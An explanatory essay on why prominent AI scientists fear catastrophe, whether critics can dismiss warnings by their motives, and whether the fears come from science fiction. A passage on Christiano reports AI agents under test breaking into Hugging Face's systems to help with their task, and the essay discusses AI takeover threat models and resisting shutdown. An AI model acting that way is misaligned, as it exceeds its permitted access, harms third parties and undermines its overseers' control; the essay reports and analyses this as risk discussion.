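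Wiener also argued that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and that they can't fully have both. This argument is weaker, because an enslaved person has wishes of their own before anyone gives them orders, while a machine may not.

### I. J. Good's change of mind

The statistician I. J. Good, who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War, was the first to describe the feedback loop now called recursive self-improvement. Turing also speculated about machines overtaking people. Good opened his 1965 paper on the subject by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", roughly what is now called a superintelligence. He called the rapid self-improvement that would follow its construction an "intelligence explosion".

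The evidence that Good later reversed himself comes from *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the filmmaker James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*. In 1998 Good received an award for computer pioneers and submitted a short, playful biography of himself in the third person, which nobody read out at the ceremony. After he died in 2009, his longtime assistant Leslie Pendleton gave Barrat a copy. In it Good said he now suspected that "survival" in the opening line of his paper should be replaced by "extinction". He wrote of himself that "he thinks we are lemmings" and that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

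This is a single document, and it reached the public through one author, Barrat, who was writing a book about the dangers of AI. But there is little reason to doubt that Good wrote it, because Barrat quotes it at length and Pendleton had told him about Good's change of mind before she found the document.

The reversal was smaller than it sounds. The famous 1965 sentence about the "last invention that man need ever make" ends with a condition, often left out, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had already written that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". By 1998 he had changed his mind about which outcome was more likely. He cited the behaviour of rival countries, not any new discovery about machines.

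### Douglas Hofstadter's fear of shallowness

At a meeting at Google in 2014, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told a room of engineers that he was terrified by what they were doing. His book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), about minds, music and mathematics, had drawn many young people into AI. One of them was Melanie Mitchell, who became his doctoral student and describes the meeting at the start of her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019).

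Hofstadter had once expected that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and that only a mind that had lived and suffered could write music that moved people. Then in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions. The composer David Cope also created a program that wrote pieces in the style of Chopin. When Hofstadter had one of them played at a music school next to a little-known piece by Chopin, many of the experts in the audience thought the program's piece was the real one.

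According to Mitchell, Douglas Hofstadter feared that creativity and emotional depth would turn out to be easy to produce with a "bag of tricks", and that humans would be left behind as "relics". She says he was not worried that AI would become malicious, or even too clever.

This human-centred anxiety combines two worries. The first is about rank, since calling humans relics implies that something better has replaced them. The second is about what people are. If a simple mechanism can produce the beauty of a Chopin mazurka, perhaps there was less in Chopin than his admirers thought, and this would trouble Hofstadter even if no machine ever surpassed a human being. That inference is doubtful, because Cope's program recombined patterns from music Chopin had already written, so its success is little evidence of how Chopin wrote it. Neither worry is a reason to think that AI will harm anyone.

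### Geoffrey Hinton and the advantage of copies

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made modern neural networks possible. He told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he had spent most of his career "trying to make neural networks more intelligent". The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that for much of that time he thought machines cleverer than people were a long way off. He now thinks they are very near. He left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks.

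His technical reason is that digital minds can share what they learn. A neural network stores its knowledge as numbers, which computers can copy exactly. A company can run a thousand copies of one model, let each learn from different documents, and then combine the changes to their numbers so that every copy benefits from what all of them have read. People can't share knowledge this way because no two brains have the same connections, so a teacher has to use words.

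In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio credits this argument to a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023, and puts human speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, dictating a model's 100 billion 16-bit numbers would take about 1,300 years, while a data centre can copy them in under a minute.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, since many of those bits are not useful knowledge and people also have libraries. But developers do train models on many machines at once and pool the results, and people can't acquire that advantage by trying harder. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to know more than any person does, but not to expect them to be dangerous. Hinton has a separate argument for the danger, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. "Being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different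 things," he said in Toronto, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026).

Geoffrey Hinton's risk estimates are easy to misread because news reports use the same figures for different outcomes. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) says that in December 2024 he gave a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* reports the same range four months later for AI eventually taking control, which people might survive. On 10 September 2026 the BBC asked him whether the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10%. The body of 董's Chinese report, *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, says he replied that 10% was not unreasonable and that such a risk was extremely hard to estimate, but its summary says he puts the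 risk above 10%.

Hinton gave the Guardian a fuller account in an interview published on 3 November. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* reports that he predicted an accident on the scale of Chernobyl, such as an attack on the power supply or a week-long failure of the financial system, and thought it might at last make governments pay attention. The Hungarian site 444 adds that he does not consider himself a doomer and still believes AI could bring a bright future, although people might turn out to have been better off without it. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* describes a new documentary in which he says his reputation has made him a spokesman and that he feels a duty to use it.

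That month he also told Channel 4 News that companies were creating alien beings and making them ever more determined to reach their goals. According to Dir.bg's *Кръстникът на AI*, he said a superintelligence that saw people as an obstacle could easily get rid of them. He proposed training AI systems to behave well rather than pursue their goals at any cost.

### What Yoshua Bengio had looked away from

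Bengio has given the most detailed account of changing his mind. He began research in 1986 and for most of his career thought of his work as pure science. In 2019 he read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument about losing control of superhuman AI, but kept working on the same things. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them.

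When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how rarely it failed. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He had argued in his own papers that AI lacked something essential for deliberate reasoning, and had spent over two years trying to add it. If scale alone could provide much of that ability, his timetable was wrong. He revised it to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

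He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He fears both loss of life and loss of control. He writes about criminals or hostile states misusing AI, carelessness, and highly autonomous systems that people can no longer stop.

Yoshua Bengio says the hardest part was what this implied about himself. Most people want to believe their work does good, and will accept a comforting argument rather than give up that belief. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he said it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb. Some news reports oversimplified the story. A BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never said to anyone.

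Bengio also writes about his grandchild, then 20 months old, whom he could not stop thinking about. By his account, pride in his work had helped him ignore Russell's argument for about four years, and love for the child later made the danger harder to put out of his mind. The child gave him more to lose, but he changed his estimate of the danger because of how well ChatGPT and GPT-4 performed. He admits that cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking, and asks people on both sides to look for their own.

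### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, changed course much faster than these men. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 9 September 2026 he announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, and wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says 100 million people saw his posts.

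The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him more fully. He wrote that "the people building AI" believe it *could* kill everyone by 2030, though news reports often present him as predicting that it will. He also wrote that he had heard executives and senior researchers express in private a fear that they tone down for the press, and that this was no marketing stunt. His evidence is therefore partly what colleagues told him, which outsiders can't check.

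Coxon objected both to the danger and to who was making the decision. According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*, he said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but feel they must win the race because no one else will act responsibly. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He asked other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without understanding its mind. But he was optimistic that companies could agree to slow down.

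Coxon's senior colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His estimate of a more than 10% chance within a decade covers only extinction. He said the company was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that he also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not on course to find one.

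Hubinger had already helped write *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a paper on how training can produce systems with unintended goals, before he joined a leading company, so his concern did not come from working there. He and Coxon agree about the danger, though only one of them left.

### Paul Christiano's shorter timetable

Paul Christiano has also worried about AI for many years. At OpenAI he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. The technique made modern chatbots possible, but in October 2026 he told reporters that it "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. He runs a non-profit that is looking for an alternative, and he puts its chance of success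 closer to 10% than to 50%.

In September he estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. On 9 November he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, according to the transcript in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He would consider a takeover terrible even if nobody died, because it would end "human sovereignty and self-determination".

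The speed of recent progress was part of what had alarmed him. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he cited a test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. AI systems had done fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and now did around 40%. He also said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than the previous decade had. In his second lecture, covered in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning, the field that produces AI. He put the odds that progress would keep accelerating at about two in three, with low confidence, up from even odds two months earlier.

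The other part was an incident in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for information that would help them with the test. Christiano saw this as an early form of takeover, though one without any attempt to overpower people.

Some reports of the lectures gave little context for his remark that a takeover would be like a coin flip. He was describing what would happen if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and he said he hoped the real probability was much lower. He also said that any number would be a subjective opinion. Yet he told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. For an AI accident to be a more likely cause of death than cancer, its lifetime probability would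 have to be at least about one in five.

Christiano's lectures frightened Hinton, who had been telling people that machines might outsmart them within ten years. Freedom Bunker reports that on 11 November, two days before he was due to brief European leaders in Dublin, Hinton said Christiano was talking about the next 18 months and called this "terrifying". 80,000 Hours gives a more careful account, in which Christiano saw a material risk in the near future but placed much of the danger further out. The two men's forecasts that week were not independent, since Hinton had shortened his timetable after listening to Christiano.

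### Sorting the fears

Most of these scientists had more than one fear, and a few of the placements below are debatable.

| Scientist | Main fear | Also present |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Lost control | Lives, responsibility |
| Good, in 1998 | Lives | Lost control |
| Hofstadter | Human standing | – |
| Hinton | Lives | Lost control, responsibility |
| Bengio | Lives | Lost control, guilt |
| Coxon | Lives | Responsibility |
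| Hubinger | Lives | – |
| Christiano | Lost control | Lives |

Guilt and responsibility never appear alone in the table, since scientists would hardly feel them without already believing that AI might be dangerous. Guilt over helping to build AI may explain why Bengio spent so much time warning people, but it can't be what first convinced him of the danger.

Hofstadter is the only one of the eight whose fear is mainly about human standing. All eight are well known and chose to speak in public, so their statements can't show how common that fear is among researchers. Some who share it may prefer to talk about safety because it sounds more respectable. Christiano's fear is harder to classify as concern for people or attachment to human rule, because he would object to a takeover that everyone survived. He might object because people would no longer govern their own lives, or because humans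 would no longer be in charge of everything else, and "human sovereignty" could mean either.

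## Can a warning be dismissed because of its motives?

A critic may be right about the motives behind a warning and still have shown very little about the danger. Critics often respond to such warnings by saying that AI companies want customers, researchers want to feel important, and some of the people who worry about extinction belong to movements with unusual beliefs.

### The genetic fallacy and the debunking argument

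The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false only by its source. A dentist earns money from every filling, but that doesn't mean a patient's teeth are healthy when she recommends one. The patient can ask to see the X-ray, which is evidence that doesn't depend on her motives.

Her motives matter more if the patients have only her word to go on. A debunking argument takes this into account. It has two premises:

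1. This cause produced the belief.
2. This cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.

If the cause of a belief has no connection to whether the belief is true, the fact that someone holds it is no evidence for it. *Debunking arguments* (Korman, 2019) gives the example of a reader who believes a book about events on a distant planet. She then learns that the book is fiction and that its author knew nothing about any such planet, so she should stop relying on it. Philosophers use arguments with this structure against beliefs about morality, mathematics, colour and religion.

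Critics of AI warnings often give evidence only that a company had a self-interested motive for its warning, such as impressing investors. To dismiss the warning on those grounds, they also need to show that the company would have issued the same warning about harmless models. A company can have both a selfish motive and good evidence of danger, just as a greedy dentist can recommend a filling for a tooth that really is decayed.

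A successful debunking argument also does not show that the belief is false. Korman points out that a debunked belief may still be accurate by chance, and other evidence may support it. He imagines a teacher who finds that all 30 students on next term's roster are called Sam. This would be a massive coincidence, but the roster is good evidence that it happened. A danger that a company had invented to sell software would also be real only by coincidence, but tests by outsiders could still show that it was real.

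### What a biased witness does to the probability

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger. She then hears a warning from a researcher who would give it 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. Of 1,000 situations that look the same to her, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe, so the researcher would give 80 correct warnings and 180 false alarms. The danger is real in 80 of the 260 situations in which she hears a warning, so she should now put the chance at about 31%.

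Suppose she finds out that he would have warned people whether or not there was danger, because his employer pays him to. She would then hear a warning in all 1,000 situations, of which 100 are dangerous, so her estimate returns to 10%. It doesn't fall to zero, because his motive gives her no evidence that the situation is safe.

| What she hears | Chance of this if the danger is real | Chance of this if it is not | Her new estimate |
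|---|---|---|---|
| A warning from a fairly reliable researcher | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| A warning from someone with a partial incentive to warn | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| A warning from someone who would warn in any case | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Silence from the fairly reliable researcher | 20% | 80% | 3% |

Most real speakers with a motive probably belong in the second row, since an incentive usually weakens testimony without making it worthless. The last row shows possible evidence of safety. Her estimate should fall if well-informed people who would readily have spoken up see nothing to worry about. Exposing a bad motive could push her estimate below 10% only if the speaker were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was.

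She needs a reason for her starting figure other than the speaker's word. If she put the danger at 10% only because AI companies told her so, discrediting the companies should lower that figure too.

The number of witnesses matters only if they are at least partly independent. A second, equally reliable researcher would raise her estimate from 31% to 64% if he had reached his view separately, but would leave it at 31% if he were merely repeating the first. A shared motive has a similar effect, so a thousand employees who would all profit from the same exaggeration may count for little more than one.

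These calculations apply to testimony, but the argument that a capable system with an unintended goal could resist shutdown is equally strong or weak whoever makes it. Critics can attack it without discussing anyone's motives. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) takes this approach to two publications that predicted disaster, examining the chain of reasoning from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment.

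### Does fear sell AI?

In an interview with El Español, *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (November 2026), the linguist Emily Bender agreed that apocalyptic warnings about AI are an economic strategy. In her view, people who say AI will kill everyone and people who say it will solve every problem both claim that companies have built all-powerful machines or soon will, which encourages customers to buy them quickly.

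*What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes a book by Bender and Hanna that calls the two camps "two sides of the same coin". The book also calls the evidence for the doom scenarios thin or even nonexistent. This separate objection is more important because it would count against the warnings even if companies lost money by making them.

Fear could help sell an AI system, though not a cigarette, because a system that can break into a bank's computers may also be good at protecting them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that companies publish alarming stories in system cards, the documents that describe how they trained a model and where it failed, because the stories are better advertising than money can buy. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included one such story but left out the prompts and help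 that people had given the model. The omission weakens the story as a warning more than the motive does, because a reader who knew about the help would find the story less alarming whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

It is harder to establish whether fear has brought in money. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the increase. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. They also note that tobacco and energy companies have typically played down the risks of their products. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about these dangers, but readers can check the figures.

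Yann LeCun rejects the idea that fear is good for sales. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports him saying that telling people AI could kill them is the worst marketing campaign imaginable. He suspects that frightening talk instead helps companies by leading to laws that keep out their competitors.

### LeCun's accusation against Amodei

This is known as regulatory capture, in which leading firms influence their industry's rules to protect their position. The argument is largely about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Companies such as Anthropic instead keep their models on their own servers and sell access.

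In a post on 22 November 2026, LeCun accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "hyping the dangers" to get open models outlawed and keep control for himself. He said Amodei had done this since GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, when Amodei worked there. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reproduces the post. LeCun had made a similar accusation in 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, also accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering".

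Anthropic has such an interest, since free models compete with the ones it sells. But Amodei's public record only partly supports the accusation. He told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that a developer who releases a model in an uncontrolled way can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. He also said that open-source AI was beneficial in most scientific fields and that the open models then available posed fairly limited risks. In July 2026 he said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. His denial doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because a rule against only the most powerful open models would still help his company.

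Readers don't have to rely on Amodei for evidence of the risk. According to NDTV's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared by a large international group of experts, found that users can remove safeguards more easily from open-weight models and that developers cannot recall the weights after releasing them. It also found that such models encourage research and competition. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks is debatable, but Amodei's motives have no bearing on the answer.

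LeCun has also given explanations of Amodei's behaviour that are hard to reconcile. In 2025 he said that someone who fears AGI but keeps working on it must be dishonest or corrupt, or else have a "huge superiority complex", according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. In October 2026 he called Amodei completely deluded. Either dishonesty or delusion would make Amodei an unreliable witness, but a deluded person sincerely believes what he says. To show that Amodei is deluded, LeCun would first have to show that the danger is not real, so the accusation can't replace an argument about the danger.

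People can also sincerely fear a technology and still build it. Coxon said his colleagues at Anthropic felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. This reasoning may be bad, and acting on it is profitable, but it would explain their behaviour without dishonesty.

People who reassure the public about AI have interests too. LeCun now runs AMI Labs, which works on an alternative to large language models, and he previously worked for Meta, which released open-weight models. Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* quotes two other critics of Anthropic. Jensen Huang complained that Amodei thinks AI is "so scary that only they should do it". Huang heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies need. A leaked memo attributed to OpenAI's chief revenue officer said that Anthropic had built its story on fear and restriction, and OpenAI competes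 with Anthropic for customers.

An assurance from someone who would call AI safe whether or not it was safe also leaves the estimate at 10%. LeCun may be right, and he has technical reasons for his view that are unrelated to his company. But anyone who ignores Amodei because of his interests should also give little weight to LeCun's confidence, and look at the reasons each of them gives.

### Who counts as an expert?

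Money is only one possible motive. In his October 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of human extinction on everyone else. He says Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of exceptionally clever men whose creations are beyond most people's understanding. On his account, their AI seems dangerous because it is the product of their genius. Ball thinks they now believe the myth themselves, so he is not accusing them of lying.

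Ball is probably right that people like to think their work matters enormously, and this could lead them to overestimate its power whether or not it is dangerous. But the industry can't have invented the fear. Wiener and Good wrote about machines escaping human control around 1960, long before today's AI companies existed. Ball himself mentions warnings by Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom made his name by building AI. Companies may still have spread the fear and profited from it.

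Ball also quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". He thinks journalists assume that the people who make a technology know best what it will do. LeCun said something similar about AI and jobs in April 2026, when he told people to ignore Amodei, Hinton, Bengio and himself and listen to economists.

This objection applies even if nobody has a bad motive. An honest person who can't tell a dangerous situation from a safe one is no more informative than someone paid to warn. Building models teaches people something about whether training produces the goals they intended, but much less about whether terrorists could manufacture a virus or whether governments would agree to stop an AI race. Biologists and historians know more about those questions. The objection is therefore a good reason to consult more kinds of experts, but not to ignore AI researchers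 on the questions they understand.

### The ideologies behind the field

Bender and colleagues also recommend *The TESCREAL bundle*, a paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. The acronym covers seven movements that they consider closely connected. These include transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology, effective altruism, which seeks ways to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace the wish to build AGI partly to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They criticise the people building AGI as well as those who fear it.

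The history may be a good reason to ask whose interests these movements neglect, but concluding from it that AI is safe would be a genetic fallacy. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also helped to invent correlation and regression, which scientists of every political opinion now use.

Longtermism explains why some people care so much about extinction, because extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. But longtermism is about how bad extinction would be, so it can't explain why someone puts the chance at 10% instead of 1%. A better explanation for exaggerated estimates might be that people join a movement because AI frightens them, and then spend their time with others who feel the same. The audience at the Harvard event on AI risk was far more worried than the researchers in surveys, and movements presumably attract worried people too.

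Eliezer Yudkowsky's hobbies have no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be controllable, though they make it easy to ridicule the online community he belongs to. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports that Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a 122-chapter work of Harry Potter fan fiction. The article is critical of the panic but does not dismiss him because his community is eccentric.

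### Warnings that bring no profit

The charge of commercial interest fits company executives much better than it fits some others who warn about AI. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, and Hinton left Google. Someone who gives up a job to say something probably believes it. Neither departure is completely convincing evidence of sincerity, though, because Coxon's resignation brought him a huge audience, and Hinton was 75 and near the end of a very successful career. Sincere people can also be wrong, so giving up a job to warn people answers the accusation of lying but doesn't show that the speaker has judged the danger correctly.

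Academics who warn about AI usually have no AI product to promote. Bengio spent most of his career at a university, and he says his new opinion of AI made him doubt the value of his life's work. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside the executives. The AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, so the companies' marketing needs can hardly explain most of the answers. Alarming claims can bring academics attention, research grants and book sales, but these rewards differ from a company's, and people can also get attention by dismissing the warnings.

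In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) conclude that the heads of AI companies may be trying to fool the public and that AI may also kill everyone. Many participants in this debate overlook that both could be true.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Other critics object to the effects of the warnings. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender (2023) urged regulators to investigate harms that AI already causes. In a post quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, she accused "AI bros" of screaming "Look a monster!" to distract people from data theft, energy use, biased systems and pollution of the information ecosystem. *Nature* made a similar case in a 2023 editorial.

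A warning can distract people and still be true. An accurate warning about an earthquake might distract a city from its housing shortage. If talk of extinction distracted people, that would be a reason to talk about it less or differently, but it wouldn't change the probability of extinction. The philosopher Huw Price, who wrote *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), replied to *Nature* by asking why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and the connections between them.

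Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from the immediate harms of AI. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, registering their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

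The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. All the headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

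Reading about existential threats led people to rate AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it raised their rating of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, the largest, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

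One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. When they repeated the test in the third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, small enough to be chance.

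The experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary people stop caring about bias or misinformation. The researchers do not seem to have wanted this result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* notes that Hoes herself called the existential fears "sci-fi doom" when she announced the findings. But participants read only five headlines, and the main results come from separate ratings. Such ratings don't measure how a minister would divide limited time between two problems, because someone can rate both nine out of ten.

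Many critics worry more about how these warnings affect policymakers than about how they affect the public. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords warned against letting exaggerated fears of human extinction distract policymakers from nearer problems, such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material. It adds that when wealthy countries decide which risks matter most, they may overlook harms elsewhere, such as the misinformation campaigns that Kenya has already experienced. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not establish what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

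Swoboda and colleagues give examples to show that governments can work on present harms while people talk about extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They add that searches for AI ethics had grown or held steady and that organisations working on it had kept their funding. These examples don't show how much more governments would have done without the talk of extinction, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for example, might do little to stop a superintelligence from escaping control, so a regulator with a small budget might have to choose between the two aims.

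## Do the fears come from science fiction?

A scientist with nothing to gain from a warning could still have got the idea of a dangerous machine from a story. Such stories are older than computers. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in the early 1920s, factory-made workers rise up and kill almost everyone. If stories like this produced the fear of superintelligence, and their writers knew nothing about how real AI would behave, the fear itself would not be evidence of danger.

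### Heffernan's case against literal reading

The literary scholar Teresa Heffernan makes this charge at length in *Orga is not Mecha* (2023). She writes that Alan Turing and I. J. Good were the first people in AI to speculate about machines overtaking humans, and that both referred to fiction when they did so. In 1951 Turing wrote that people should at some stage expect machines to take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'".

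*Erewhon* (1872) is a satire. Its characters become so afraid of evolving machines that they destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, after a long quarrel over whether a kind of laundry mangle is dangerous. Butler explained in a later preface that he had applied Darwin's theory to machines as an example of a "specious misuse of analogy". Heffernan thinks that Turing mistook the satire for a forecast, and that people in the AI industry have read fiction too literally ever since.

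She offers a psychological explanation for why they believe the story. She blames the industry for environmental and social damage that its members can't bring themselves to acknowledge. Some of them may be cynical, but she thinks the sincere ones unconsciously blame an imaginary rogue machine instead of themselves. When Hinton says that a much cleverer AI would be very good at manipulating people, she thinks he is mistaking violence and manipulation for signs of intelligence and projecting them onto machines.

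Heffernan also contrasts the fear of AI with climate science, which has decades of measurements behind it, whereas she thinks the AI industry offers fiction instead of evidence. This is the strongest part of her case, because it would count against the fear even if nobody in the industry felt guilty.

But Turing did give reasons. Just before he mentioned *Erewhon*, he wrote that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. These reasons are brief and speculative, but a reader can assess them without having heard of Butler. The second resembles Hinton's argument that digital minds can share what they learn.

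The claim about displaced guilt seems hard to test. It also fits some of the worried scientists badly, since Wiener wrote before there was an AI industry to feel guilty about, and Bengio discusses his guilt openly.

### Scientists who worked with fiction

I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be docile. He added that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". The director Stanley Kubrick later consulted him and Marvin Minsky for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the computer HAL 9000 kills most of a spaceship's crew.

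Some of the film's ideas about AI therefore came from scientists. Kubrick said that most advanced computer theorists thought a machine that was cleverer than people and could learn from experience would inevitably develop emotions such as fear, love, hate and envy. Researchers later measured their own machines against HAL. Heffernan describes this as a circle in which fiction inspires science that inspires more fiction. If she is right, the resemblance between a film and a scientist's warning doesn't show which came first, and the two aren't independent evidence of the danger.

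Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction novelist, popularised the idea of the singularity, a point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world beyond recognition. Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?* quotes his 1993 prediction that people would have the technology to create such an intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". By 2023 nobody had built one. Vinge also considered that the intelligence might be people who had improved their own brains with biotechnology or electronics, rather than a rebellious computer.

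In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that science fiction has influenced several generations of computer scientists. Some colleges use it to introduce students to AI. He worries that science fiction makes certain ideas attractive whether or not they are valid, and draws attention away from alternatives. He traces the idea of runaway AI from the mathematician John von Neumann, who considered and rejected it in the 1940s, through Good to Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

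The influence of science fiction could explain why researchers thought of a machine takeover before they thought of, say, a slow loss of influence over institutions, but it can't show that a takeover is impossible. Grba's more serious objection is that Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world but treats the possibility of creating one as obvious. This objection doesn't depend on whether science fiction influenced Bostrom.

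Fiction has also drawn scientists' attention to real dangers. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic bombs shortly before he worked out, in 1933, how a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. The novel helped him see what his idea could lead to. Physicists then had to test the idea by experiment, and it worked.

### Why a story can feel like evidence

One reason stories might distort people's estimates is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named it in 1973, asked people whether the letter K appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most chose the first, because words that begin with K are easier to think of, although K is more common as the third letter. Similarly, someone who has watched many fictional robot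 uprisings might think a real one more likely because it is easy to imagine.

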